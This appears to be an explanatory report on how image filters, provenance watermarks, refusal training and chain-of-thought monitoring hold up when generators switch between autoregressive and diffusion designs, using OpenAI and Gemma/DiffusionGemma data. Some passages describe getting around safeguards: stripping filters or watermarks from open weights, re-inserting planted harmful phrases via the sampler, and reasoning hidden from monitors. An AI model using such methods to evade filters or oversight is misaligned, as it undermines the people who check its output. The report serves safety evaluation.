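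Using the direction to strengthen refusal in a diffusion language model also seems to be untested. Adding a vector during sampling is simple, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) does this with other features at every denoising step, either at all positions or only at those the model is updating. Choosing the strength is harder because activations in these models vary with the share of hidden tokens (*Steering Without Breaking*, 2026), so a value of α that suits the first step may be wrong for the last. Since the early steps matter most, a developer could start by adding the direction only in those steps and measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests. Dream already refuses more than a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts, which leaves little room to strengthen refusal further.

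## Filters and provenance labels around OpenAI's image generators

Besides training a model to refuse requests, a company that runs its own image generator can use separate programs to check requests and pictures and to label the output. These should be the easiest protections to keep when the generator changes, and OpenAI has made such a change. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the earlier DALL·E generator as a diffusion model and the new one, 4o image generation, as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*, the new generator became the standard for all users, while DALL·E remained available as a separate option.

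### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

A request to 4o image generation can be blocked at three points. The chat model can refuse to call the image generator. If it does call it, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures. After generation, more classifiers and a multimodal reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content rules inspect the finished picture. DALL·E 3 was also a tool that the chat model called, so filters could go at the same points after OpenAI moved from diffusion to autoregressive generation.

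OpenAI reused some filters across its products. It scans all of them for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), partly with software from the non-profit Thorn that compares uploads with known CSAM. It also adapted an age classifier from its video generator, Sora, to recognise children in uploaded photographs. On nearly 4,000 test images, the adapted classifier recognised 97% of photorealistic children but 78% of photorealistic adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children.

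OpenAI changed some of its rules along with the generator. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but it allowed 4o image generation to depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It also became more permissive about borderline violence and added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style. Differences between the two systems' outputs would therefore partly reflect these policy changes.

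The addendum lists three capabilities that bring new risks: transforming uploaded pictures, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including for text and diagrams. None of them requires an autoregressive model, though the addendum attributes them to the "fundamental difference" between autoregressive and diffusion models. Flux Kontext, a flow model, also edits uploaded pictures, and diffusion models can produce photorealistic ones. The new risks come from what the generator can do, so a diffusion model with the same capabilities would have raised them too.

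OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals, keeping the prompt and output filters on throughout.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with refusals | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | Acceptable requests refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on human attacks | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
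| Modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The refusals prevented little unsafe output that the filters had missed, and on the first two sets they blocked many more acceptable requests. They helped most with violent, abusive and hateful pictures in the human attacks, where they cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. Without a test of the generator alone, it's impossible to tell from these figures how much the filters prevented.

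### What each filter catches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) fills that gap for a later generator. The card doesn't give the model's family, so its results are evidence about filters around a changing product but can't be treated as evidence about another change of family. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged each picture ten times. For the pictures that broke the rules, OpenAI then checked whether the prompt filter or the image filter would have stopped them.

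OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can use tools before it generates an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe image. Few images broke the rules, so OpenAI repeated prompts to collect more that did.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
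| Of these, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating pictures per attempt, yet the share of all pictures that were unsafe and would have reached the user barely fell, from 0.87% to 0.84%. If the filters had still caught 96.1% of the violating pictures, that share would have fallen to about 0.26%. The filters probably caught a smaller proportion because thinking mode had already dealt with the obvious requests, which are the easiest for filters to catch. A filter's recall, the share of harmful items it catches, therefore depends on the generator, so a developer can't assume that recall measured on one generator will hold for the next.

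The prompt filter lost 29 points of recall, while the image filter lost only 10. A prompt filter has to predict what image a request will produce, which depends on the generator, while an image filter can check the image itself.

Using both filters still helps because they mostly make different mistakes. In standard mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of violating pictures and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If these errors were independent, 2.9% of violating pictures would get past both filters, and the actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the corresponding figures were 12.0% and 12.5%.

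### Protection inside and outside the generator

In September 2026, OpenAI tested the next version on another set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which doesn't identify the generator's family either, sorts the results into safe pictures, blocked requests, and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. These are the results for the main model, called Sunburst:

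| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe and shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

In most categories, harmful requests usually produced harmless pictures. The generator may have avoided the harmful content because of its training, or the prompts may have failed to elicit it. Sexual content was the exception, because the filters blocked nine in ten of those requests.

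Sunburst might not have drawn a sexual picture for all of those requests, because the "blocked" column combines prompts stopped before generation with finished pictures stopped afterwards. The results for Images 2.0 suggest that few of the blocked prompts would have led to safe pictures. In the newer test, 24.7% of prompts to that model ended in a block or an unsafe picture. In its own card, where every prompt led to a picture, 22.0% of the pictures broke the rules. The two sets of prompts may differ, though.

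The filters also seem to work better in some categories than in others. Excluding requests that ended in a safe picture, they stopped 99.4% of sexual requests and 78% of requests involving wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in the picture, whereas a diagram is harmful only if its instructions would work.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between versions in the share of unsafe pictures shown in any category. For sexual content, the share was 0.52% with Sunburst, 1.04% with a second model called Flare, and 2.07% with Images 2.0. These percentages could come from as few as 193 prompts, in which case they would represent one, two and four pictures. The overall rise in safe pictures, from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst, was statistically significant.

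Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so about 1% is not the rate at which ChatGPT shows unsafe pictures. But people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million were unsafe and got past the filters, 4,000 unsafe images would reach users each week.

### New kinds of input and output

Because filters work on text and pixels, a developer can connect an old one to a new generator without retraining either. For example, OpenAI's free moderation model for developers accepts text and images from any source. The version described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated six months before the release of 4o image generation, and OpenAI was still offering it in June 2026. It may not be as accurate on the newer images.

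Image editing is the clearest case in which an old filter can miss abuse. "Take off the jacket" is harmless for a picture of a shop dummy but may be abusive for a photograph of a colleague. A filter that checks only the prompt can't distinguish the two, and one that checks only the uploaded picture would pass the photograph. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses the prompt and the picture together. When it launched 4o image generation, it banned all edits of photorealistic children rather than rely on such judgements.

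Legible text in pictures created another gap in the filters. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough to potentially help. A filter designed to find nudity and gore is unlikely to catch a chart, so OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety rules for images. It tested the resulting filter on 772 such pictures and found it about as accurate as its text filters.

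For Images 2.5, OpenAI also adapted its tests of dangerous knowledge in language models. The generator had to draw a picture showing its reasoning and its answer, and OpenAI graded the answer. Neither version reached the company's threshold for high biological or cyber risk, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can also make animated GIFs. A filter that checks only one frame could miss harmful content in another. Fan and colleagues saw a similar problem in video, where nudity they had erased from the opening frames sometimes returned later.

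### Classifiers trained on older pictures

A classifier might also fail because new pictures look different from those it was trained on. If many of its training pictures came from an older generator, it could come to rely on that generator's faults, such as waxy skin or malformed hands. More realistic output would then make the classifier less accurate, even if the subject stayed the same. OpenAI's cards for 4o, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 do not report results from running one fixed classifier on comparable pictures from successive generators, which would be the obvious test.

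There is better evidence that one classifier can do much worse on some pictures than on others. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier with detailed test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An overall recall figure would have hidden this gap. A similar gap could exist for pictures from a new generator, although this result doesn't show that it does.

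The new classifier has a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images, so a flagged image would be nearly twice as likely to be abusive. SafetyKit, an early partner, found that it detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* proposes that classifier makers report performance on photographs and AI-generated images separately, which would show whether a classifier is falling behind the generators.

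Filters can also block too much. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports requesting six pictures from the generator behind Images 2.0 and receiving none, because the output filter flagged them as sexual. The developer says the same kind of request always succeeded in ChatGPT, and couldn't tell whether the generator had made bad pictures or the filter was stricter for developers. This is only one complaint, but it shows why the generator and its filters need to be tested together.

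### Signed metadata and post-hoc watermarks

OpenAI also labels its pictures so that people can find out where they came from. It attached C2PA metadata to every picture from 4o image generation and has continued to do so. C2PA is an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin. The software puts a hash, a short fingerprint of the picture's data, in a record that names the tool used, then signs the record with a private key. To check the picture, a viewer's software computes the hash again and verifies the signature with the matching public key.

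If someone alters the picture, the hashes no longer match, and nobody can forge a record in OpenAI's name without the private key. A valid record is therefore strong evidence of where a picture came from. A missing record is not evidence either way, because anyone can delete the record and a screenshot creates a new file without one.

A post-hoc watermark goes into the pixels, so deleting the metadata doesn't remove it. Developers typically train two networks together. One, W, makes small changes to a finished picture x to hide a message m. The other, D, tries to read the message after a random edit a, such as compression or cropping. The loss has the form

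loss = error between D(a(W(x, m))) and m + λ · ‖W(x, m) − x‖²

The formula's first term rewards a message that survives editing, and the second keeps the watermark's changes to the picture small. The generator doesn't appear in the formula, and the training pictures can be ordinary photographs. By contrast, the trained detectors for noise-pattern watermarks had to learn how each generator links noise to pictures.

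OpenAI added an invisible watermark to Images 2.0 and uses Google DeepMind's SynthID for Images 2.5. SynthID-Text shares the brand name but would be much harder to transfer to another generator, because it works during generation.

The metadata can hold a detailed record but is easy to lose, so it helps to pair it with a watermark, which holds little information but is harder to remove. It is unclear how much harder, because OpenAI's card gives no detection rates for edited pictures. An attacker could also have a diffusion model redraw the picture, the kind of attack that removed many of the watermarks in image tokens.

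Both labels record how a file was made, not whether its content is true. Someone could upload a genuine photograph, ask for a trivial edit, and receive a copy with OpenAI's labels. The labels would be correct, but people could use them to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated.

### The legal duty to mark output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

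The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to give systems already on the market more time. The duty is the same for all four generator families, but the work needed to meet it differs. Image providers can add metadata and a post-hoc watermark to any generator's output. Plain text has no pixels to adjust and loses its metadata when copied, so text providers depend more on watermarks applied during generation, which need redesigning for diffusion language models.

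### Why open-weight models lose these layers

OpenAI can enforce its filters and labels because every request passes through its servers. Someone who downloads the weights of Stable Diffusion or Flux can leave out any step before or after the generator. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes the image filter for Stable Diffusion as a separate model derived from CLIP, and the generator works just as well without the filter.

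The loss would be greatest where safety depends most on the filters. If OpenAI released Sunburst's weights, users without the filters might get unsafe pictures from up to 90% of the sexual prompts in its test, compared with up to 17% of the violent ones. These are upper limits because some blocked prompts would have produced safe pictures.

A developer can make a watermark harder to skip by training the image decoder to add it to every picture, so that there is no separate step to delete. But a user can still replace the decoder with a compatible one that adds no mark, or fine-tune the decoder to stop adding it.

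The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the marking duty, so a provider that releases an open image generator in the EU still has to mark its output. Even if the provider includes a watermark, a user can delete the code that adds it. But companies that host open models for their customers can add the same kinds of filters and labels on their own servers as OpenAI does.

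## Recent diffusion language models and what they require to be tested again

OpenAI changed its content rules as well as its generator when it moved from DALL·E to 4o image generation. Google has since released two language models that differ mainly in how they generate text: Gemma 4, an open autoregressive model, and DiffusionGemma, a diffusion version of it from June 2026. DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time, and its main advantage is speed. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, compared with 303 for the fastest autoregressive setup of the same model. In the launch post *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) call the model experimental and recommend ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

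### The same model before and after conversion

Google built DiffusionGemma from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, so it inherited whatever refusal training that model had. DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for any one token. Google first fine-tuned it to recover clean text from noisy blocks, then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers while cutting the number of steps. The two stages together used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

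This may have changed the model's refusals. The technical report lists helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction-following as examples of what the reinforcement learning targeted, without mentioning refusals. In the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe output.

The published safety results don't show whether DiffusionGemma or Gemma 4 refuses more reliably. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, compares the two models on 15 tests of ability, and DiffusionGemma does worse on 14 of them. The card gives no figures for safety. It reports only "minimal policy violations" in tests without filters and a significant improvement over Gemma 3. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's results in nearly the same terms. The DiffusionGemma card also refers to "all model sizes", although the model comes in one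 size, so Google probably adapted the text from Gemma 4's. Google may still have tested DiffusionGemma's safety.

Gemma 3 is also a weak safety baseline. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks from automated searches for adversarial prompts succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, about 15 points more than on Gemma 2, and 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4. The two automated judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful, but the rise and fall also appeared in a count of answers that weren't refusals. If attacks on a diffusion model succeeded 25% of the time, it would do better than Gemma 3, but the attacks would still succeed about twice as often as on Gemma 4.

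DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 differ in more than the order in which they generate text. DiffusionGemma has had extra training, a small added network, and attention that runs in both directions within a block. It also writes shorter answers, averaging about 4,000 tokens on seven tests, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma can still generate from left to right with the same weights, so researchers can separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of diffusion.

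| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |

In mathematics, 4 points of the loss came with the extra training and 15 with the switch to diffusion. In coding, 6 points came with the training and 2 with the switch. The same three runs on a set of harmful requests would show whether any change in refusals comes from generation order. This would be a much cleaner test than comparing LLaDA with Llama, and researchers could also use it to compare refusal directions.

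### Random tokens instead of placeholders

DiffusionGemma doesn't fit neatly among the masked generators, because it has no placeholder token. It starts a block with 256 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 262,000, then repeats the following steps:

1. The network predicts a probability for every token at every position, and the sampler draws a candidate for each position.
2. The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability.
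3. It accepts candidates in that order for as long as the entropies of the positions already accepted add up to no more than 0.1.
4. It fills every other position with a new random token.

If four positions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40, the sampler accepts the first three and leaves the fourth for later, because the entropies of the first three already add up to 0.13. Sampling ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the top predictions match those of the previous step, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average. The finished block then becomes fixed context for the next one.

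Each step also passes on a summary of its predictions, called self-conditioning. For each position, it averages the vectors e of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities p:

s = Σ p(token) · e(token)

If the model assigns 70% probability to "old" and 30% to "new", the next step receives a blend of the two, even if the sampler has put a random word in that position.

Within a block, the algorithm samples every position again at each step, including those it accepted before, although O'Donoghue and Flennerhag describe the model as "locking in correct tokens". Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents this resampling as the main advantage over masked diffusion, where a word stays once it has replaced a placeholder. Several of the defences and watermarks designed for LLaDA and Dream rely on words staying fixed in this way.

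| Assumption | What happens in DiffusionGemma | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten positions hold a placeholder | They hold random words | ReFuse's classifier for the empty answer would read vectors for 256 random tokens, different on every run |
| An accepted token stays | The sampler draws it again | RAEC would have to restore its refusal word at every step |
| Masking a token again erases it | Self-conditioning still carries the old prediction | DiffuGuard would have to clear those vectors too |
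| Each position is filled once | A position can gain and lose a token repeatedly | dgMARK has no single filling order in which to hide its signal |

A context-based watermark could fail without any error message. Every position has a left neighbour from the first step, so a program that only checks whether the neighbour exists would compute green lists from random tokens. The method of Gloaguen and colleagues should be easier to adapt, because it can use the predicted probabilities at every position and ignore the random tokens. The boost to green tokens would also have to be added to the raw scores. DiffusionGemma's final output is the token with the highest raw score at each position, so a boost applied only when drawing candidates could be lost at the last step.

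The ability to revise text within a block might help the model refuse. If an attacker plants a harmful phrase in the current block, the normal sampler will redraw it, and the model has a chance to turn the answer into a refusal. But anyone running the open weights can edit the sampler to put the phrase back at each step. The model also can't revise earlier blocks, so harmful text there works much like a planted opening in an autoregressive model's answer. No published study appears to have measured how often DiffusionGemma switches from complying to refusing partway through a block.

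### Mercury and Gemini Diffusion

Companies already use diffusion language models in their products. Inception, an American start-up, sells access to its Mercury models but keeps the weights private. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that Mercury 2 generates 1,009 tokens per second and costs much less than similar models. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception's chief executive, Ermon, writes that the newer version is, to the company's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. Ermon also says that thousands of developers have built with Mercury and that dozens of large customers run it in production.

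The post announcing Mercury 2.5 covers quality, speed, price and customers, but contains no safety results. Some of the uses it describes would also need different tests from those for a chatbot. The coding company Augment Code uses Mercury to condense long sessions and to choose which model handles a request. Mercury might leave an instruction such as "do not delete the database" out of a summary, and a test made up of harmful questions wouldn't detect that failure.

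Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page presents an earlier model as an experimental demo. The page reports the model's speed and ten benchmark scores but nothing about safety. DiffusionGemma therefore comes with more safety information than Mercury 2.5 or Gemini Diffusion, and it is the only one of the three whose weights outsiders can examine.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model read it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers.

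It works partly because of how autoregressive models compute. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many successive operations before it has to produce a token. To solve a longer problem, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, which makes the text part of the computation. Each sentence can depend only on what came before it. A diffusion model, however, can run an unfinished block through the network dozens of times, and its later sentences can shape its earlier ones.

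*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares the opaque serial depth of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, which is the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. The upper bound is 21,235 for Gemma 4 and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, or 28.6 times as much. The DiffusionGemma figure assumes 48 steps and treats everything passed between them as unreadable. If those intermediate states are readable, DiffusionGemma's upper bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

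Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are readable by reducing them to the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model still did as well on tests of mathematics, coding and science, so it wasn't relying on information hidden in the rest. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. Most of the intermediate states are therefore early guesses at the answer. The tokens without such a match could still carry reasoning that matters for monitoring.

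The team also ran both models through OpenAI's monitorability tests. In one type, the evaluators change the prompt, check whether the change affects the model's behaviour, and ask a monitor to detect this from the text. The two models scored about the same. This is encouraging, but the answers ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma is autoregressive from one block to the next. A test in which all the reasoning fits inside one block would be harder, and nobody has built one yet. The comparison also provides little evidence about outright misconduct, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one dataset designed to catch it.

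Two examples show what a monitor could miss. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the explanation. It initially favoured 9, which counts 400 itself, then filled in its explanation and changed the answer to 8. In an autoregressive model, an explanation that follows the answer can't have produced it, but here the explanation did produce the final answer. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it, so a necessary step in the reasoning doesn't appear in the finished text.

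A developer can recover such steps by recording the top predictions at each pass, but this gives the monitor much more to process and makes it more expensive to run. Engels and colleagues also warn that their results may depend on how Google trained this model. Larger blocks or more reinforcement learning could make the intermediate states harder to read.

Autoregressive models are becoming harder to monitor too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as base models improved at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what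 its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied one such architectural change, running a model's layers several times before it writes each token. More loops reduced monitorability on some tasks but not on others, and changes in the length of the reasoning didn't explain the difference. Looped models still write from left to right, so generation order alone doesn't guarantee that the text contains the reasoning.

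### What to run again

A developer who converts a language model to diffusion should first repeat the refusal tests and compare the results for the old and new versions. The tests should include a new search for attack prompts, because the old prompts can miss weaknesses. In the Gemma study, prompts evolved against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 2.4% of the time, while a fresh search succeeded 12.3% of the time. The tests should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

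Safety tests of an open model should cover every way a user can run it. Someone with DiffusionGemma's weights can switch between diffusion and left-to-right generation, or change the number of steps. If an attack works on 10% of requests in each mode, but on different requests, a user who tries both will succeed on 20%.

Classifiers and steering vectors made for Gemma 4 need new tests as well, because the conversion may have shifted the activations they rely on. Watermark detection rates need to be measured again. A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it can read finished text only once per block, so the developer has to decide whether to hold back each block until the filter has checked it.

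The monitorability tests are easy to repeat because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's datasets, along with code, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). For a diffusion model, a developer should run the tests once with only the final text and once with the intermediate predictions added. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. If a new design lowers monitorability, the old safety case no longer holds, even if the model is no more capable.

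Researchers have made the clearest calls for testing after a design change. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. The Gemma study recommends a full safety evaluation after any architectural change. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels and colleagues propose auditing new architectures in which more of the computation is hidden, and offer their own audit as a precedent.

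Company policy is less specific on this point. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* refers to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google's model card for DiffusionGemma doesn't mention any test prompted by its new generation method. A capability threshold is a poor trigger for retesting after this kind of change. DiffusionGemma is less capable than Gemma 4 on nearly every published test, so it would be unlikely to cross a threshold that Gemma 4 had not, even if the conversion had weakened its refusals.
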